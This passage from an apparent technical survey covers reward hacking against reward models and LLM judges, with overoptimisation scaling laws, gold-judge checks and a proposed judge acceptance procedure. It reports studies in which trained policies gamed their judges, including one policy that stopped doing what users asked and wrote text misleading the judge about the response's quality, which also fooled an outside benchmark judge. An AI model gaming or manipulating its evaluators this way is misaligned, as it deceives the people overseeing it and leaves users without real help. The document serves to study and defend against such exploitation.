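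The formula also mishandles negative rewards, because multiplying them by a small probability raises them instead of lowering them. At γ = 1, a response with a reward of −4 would receive −0.4 if the auditor assigns a 10% probability that it is genuine. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so anyone who adopts this method should first shift the scores so that the responses in question have positive rewards.

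*HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining by editing the final layer, which turns the reward model's internal representation into a score. It takes pairs in which an exploitative response outscores a good one, averages the difference between their representations, and removes that direction from the layer's weights. At full strength, this makes the average margin on those pairs exactly zero, so the good responses still don't outscore the exploitative ones on average. The edit also removes any useful information that lies in the same direction.

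Repairing the reward model may not be enough if a policy has already learned to exploit it. *ARES* (2026) therefore repairs both. Its reward model's accuracy on one set of safety questions in RewardBench rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its accuracy on Chat Hard stayed about the same, at 83.6% compared with 84.0%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a risk of repeated repair, which is that the policy and the evaluator can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Fresh human judgments are the obvious protection because neither model has adapted to them.

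## Testing a judge while a model is optimised against it

A policy's answers change as it trains, so a judge's results on a fixed test set go out of date during the run. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school maths problems. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter judge set to accept 80% of right answers also accepted 16% of a small policy's wrong answers. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning against it, the unchanged judge accepted 47% of the wrong answers the policy now wrote.

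Fixed tests have other weaknesses. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy quality rested on only four reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. Small test sets can mislead even when nobody trains a policy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 cases, but it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

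The standard check therefore optimises against the evaluator and watches what happens:

1. Optimise against the evaluator, either by best-of-n with increasing n or by reinforcement learning with saved checkpoints.
2. At each n or checkpoint, score the same outputs with the evaluator and with a gold judge, meaning a stronger evaluator or people.
3. Find the point where the gold score stops rising while the evaluator's score continues to rise.

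### The shape of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran this check as a controlled experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

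The gold score first rose and then fell, in a pattern regular enough to fit with a formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the two curves are

gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's mistakes reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

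In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. Quality falls back to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million responses. In practice, best-of-n uses far fewer samples than that, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the model away from its starting point for as long as training continues.

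A falling gold score is evidence of systematic mistakes in the proxy. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising against it would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise. With equal variance in quality and noise, each point gained on the proxy would raise the gold score by half a point. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

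Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit found with best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

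The regular shape has held up with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its revised law explains 97% to 99% of the variation. But in both experiments the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and cautioned that the laws might not hold for stronger ones.

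### Running the check on an LLM judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a practical version of the check in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each response against a rubric of weighted criteria written for that question. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark.

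GPT-4o-mini's score and the gold score both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, while the gold score averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a judge that is always lenient will produce a gap without it. Yang and colleagues therefore look only at whether the score curves diverge. A constant bias moves a whole curve up or down but can't make one fall while the other rises. A gold judge whose mistakes change along with the policy could still cause a divergence, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini credited wrongly and how the outputs changed. Both analyses pointed to formulaic answers.

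When the gold score stays flat, a developer needs a control run to know whether the judge is the cause. Wang trained policies against judges in 12 combinations. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, even though the judges accepted more and more answers. Wang then repeated the training with the known correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges caused its earlier flat results. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat results may have come from the training recipe.

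Accuracy also has to be measured without random sampling, because training can raise sampled accuracy just by making a policy give its most common answer more often. This explained most of the rise in the smaller policy's sampled accuracy, which went from 22% to as much as 47% under one judge. When Wang had the policies always choose their most likely next word, accuracy hardly changed during training.

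The wrong answers that these judges accepted often looked ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was given as 31 instead of 41. Near-identical pairs test whether a judge catches this kind of error.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure what the policy is currently learning. At each checkpoint, they take the rubric criteria that the training judge has credited since the previous checkpoint and compute the share that three frontier models unanimously reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Results on an outside medical benchmark were consistent with this, as the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained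 with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

A gold judge that uses the training rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger training judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original policy when they graded without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. At least one gold evaluation should therefore not use the rubric.

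### When the gold judge is deceived

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Comparing two judges, like comparing Adv-RM's two reward models, can't reveal a bias they share. If a policy finds outputs that raise both judges' biases equally, both scores rise and the gap between them stays the same, whatever happens to true quality.

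*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from March 2026, tested judges by training policies against them. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the trained judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

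All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse. When policies were trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their gold scores kept rising.

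Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict these outcomes. The table gives it as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
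| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest led to high gold scores, so a developer choosing by agreement alone would have chosen the wrong judge.

But the high gold scores did not mean that the responses were good. The researchers read 100 outputs from one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the response. The judge's prompt already contained rules against such manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

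The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that scores one response | 89.6 | 39.1 |
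| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

GPT-4.1 ranked manipulative outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model above its own answers in creative writing, and in one case on hard prompts too. The Qwen-based policies did worse on this benchmark, so the effect depends on the policy as well as the judge.

The researchers conclude that reasoning judges are better at producing policies that the gold judge rates highly, and that they need to learn from the gold judge's reasoning to do so. They also warn against relying on a single LLM judge or benchmark. The high ratings may have a less favourable explanation. A judge that imitates another's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the copy will fool the original. That would explain why the judges trained without imitation didn't produce policies with high gold scores, although the experiment can't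 separate copied blind spots from better judgment.

A gold judge should therefore come from a different model family from the training judge, and it shouldn't have supplied the training judge's labels or reasoning. Even this may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 had supplied neither labels nor reasoning. People also have to read some of the outputs.

### When newer models write the responses

Judges also lose accuracy as the models they grade improve, even when nobody optimises against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, divided nine models into an older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges by three methods on pairs of right and wrong answers from one group, then tested them on both groups. A judge scored on a pair only if it chose the right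 answer in both presentation orders.

All nine judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on them in every case, by 4.1 points on average and up to 7.6, but lowered accuracy on the older answers by an average of 1.1 points.

Judges seem to lose accuracy on newer models' answers mostly because those answers are unfamiliar, which retraining can fix, rather than because the mistakes are harder to spot. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones.

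Retraining needn't start from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on newer answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on those answers. The third, based on Llama-3.1-8B, remained 3.3 points behind.

Unfamiliar questions reduce a judge's accuracy even more than unfamiliar answers do. Judges were about 5 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a judge's accuracy.

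These losses are probably smaller than a developer would see in reinforcement learning. The newer models in this study had never trained against the judges, so their mistakes weren't selected to fool the judges.

### An acceptance procedure

The procedure below combines these results with the tests from earlier sections. Its numbers are starting points, since no study has tested the whole procedure.

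#### Before use

The test set should consist of private pairs built from recent outputs of the policy the judge will score, with questions that aren't in the judge's training data. It should include near-identical pairs, pairs in which the wrong answer is better presented, paraphrases and ties.

Testers can then submit the known empty and misleading answers to the judge and count how often the policy produces each pattern. Lyu and colleagues multiply the judge's false positive rate on a pattern by this frequency to get the pattern's exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded responses expected per training step. In a step with 256 responses, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time but that makes up 0.5% of responses has an exposure of 0.8. A pattern that the judge accepts only 20% of the time but that makes up 5% of responses has an exposure of 2.6, so it is the more urgent problem.

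In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one with the highest false positive rate in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had taught their policies these patterns, which were otherwise too rare for exploitation to begin within 300 steps. An exposure audit also covers only the patterns on its list, so it can't replace the optimisation check.

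That check should start with best-of-n, because it requires no training and one large set of samples covers every smaller n. If the judge will supply rewards, a reinforcement learning trial as long as the planned run should follow. In the March 2026 study, the gold scores began to rise steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a 300-step trial would have missed the manipulation. The trial should include hard prompts, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on those.

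The judge is acceptable if the gold score is still near its peak at the planned amount of optimisation and people agree that the outputs have improved.

#### During training

It helps to have the training judge and the gold judge score the policy's answers to the same held-out prompts about every 20 steps. The gold judge's grades can cost as much as the training judge's grading between checks. For example, a training judge that grades 1,024 responses per step grades about 20,000 in 20 steps, which costs about the same as 1,000 grades from a gold judge that is 20 times as expensive.

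People should also read a random sample of outputs. A sample of 59, the size suggested earlier for checking labels, will very probably include at least one example of any behaviour that occurs in 5% of outputs. If both scores rise suddenly, people should read more outputs, because the policy may have started producing responses that both judges overrate.

For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no gold judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without it. In all four of their main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the gold score's peak. The signal can't detect flaws that the rubric omits.

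#### When to stop

Training should stop when the gold score is below its best value by more than the margin of error at two consecutive checks. With 1,000 prompts and an average score of 30%, that margin is at most 2.8 points, about the size of the decline Yang and colleagues saw on medical questions. With 200 prompts, it would be up to 6.4 points, too wide to detect such a decline.

It is worth going back to the best checkpoint and scoring it again on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. Optimisation should stop at once if people find outputs that ignore the request or try to influence the judge, however good both scores are.

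Adv-RM and varying the rubric both make the timing less critical. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the rubric's criteria at each step, which raised the late-training gold score on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%.

#### When to retrain the judge

Developers should retrain the judge when the policy changes to a new base model, when the judge's accuracy on newly labelled outputs falls below its level when it was accepted, or when people find a new kind of exploitation. They should label recent outputs, add them to the old data and continue training from the existing judge. The current judge's mistakes are good templates for near-identical pairs. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36% of the criteria that judges wrongly credited had several parts, only some of which the response met. Weak and strong judges made this mistake in similar proportions.

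Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how often to retrain the reward model. If α and β stay constant and the distances of successive rounds add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd ln k compared with a single round. Eight rounds would raise the score three times as much as two but require four times as many new reward models.

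*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adapts the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal representations. Scores from different training steps therefore come from different versions of the reward model, so only an unchanged gold evaluation can show whether the policy is improving.

After any repair, the judge should go through the whole acceptance test again. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the policy learned to exploit another.
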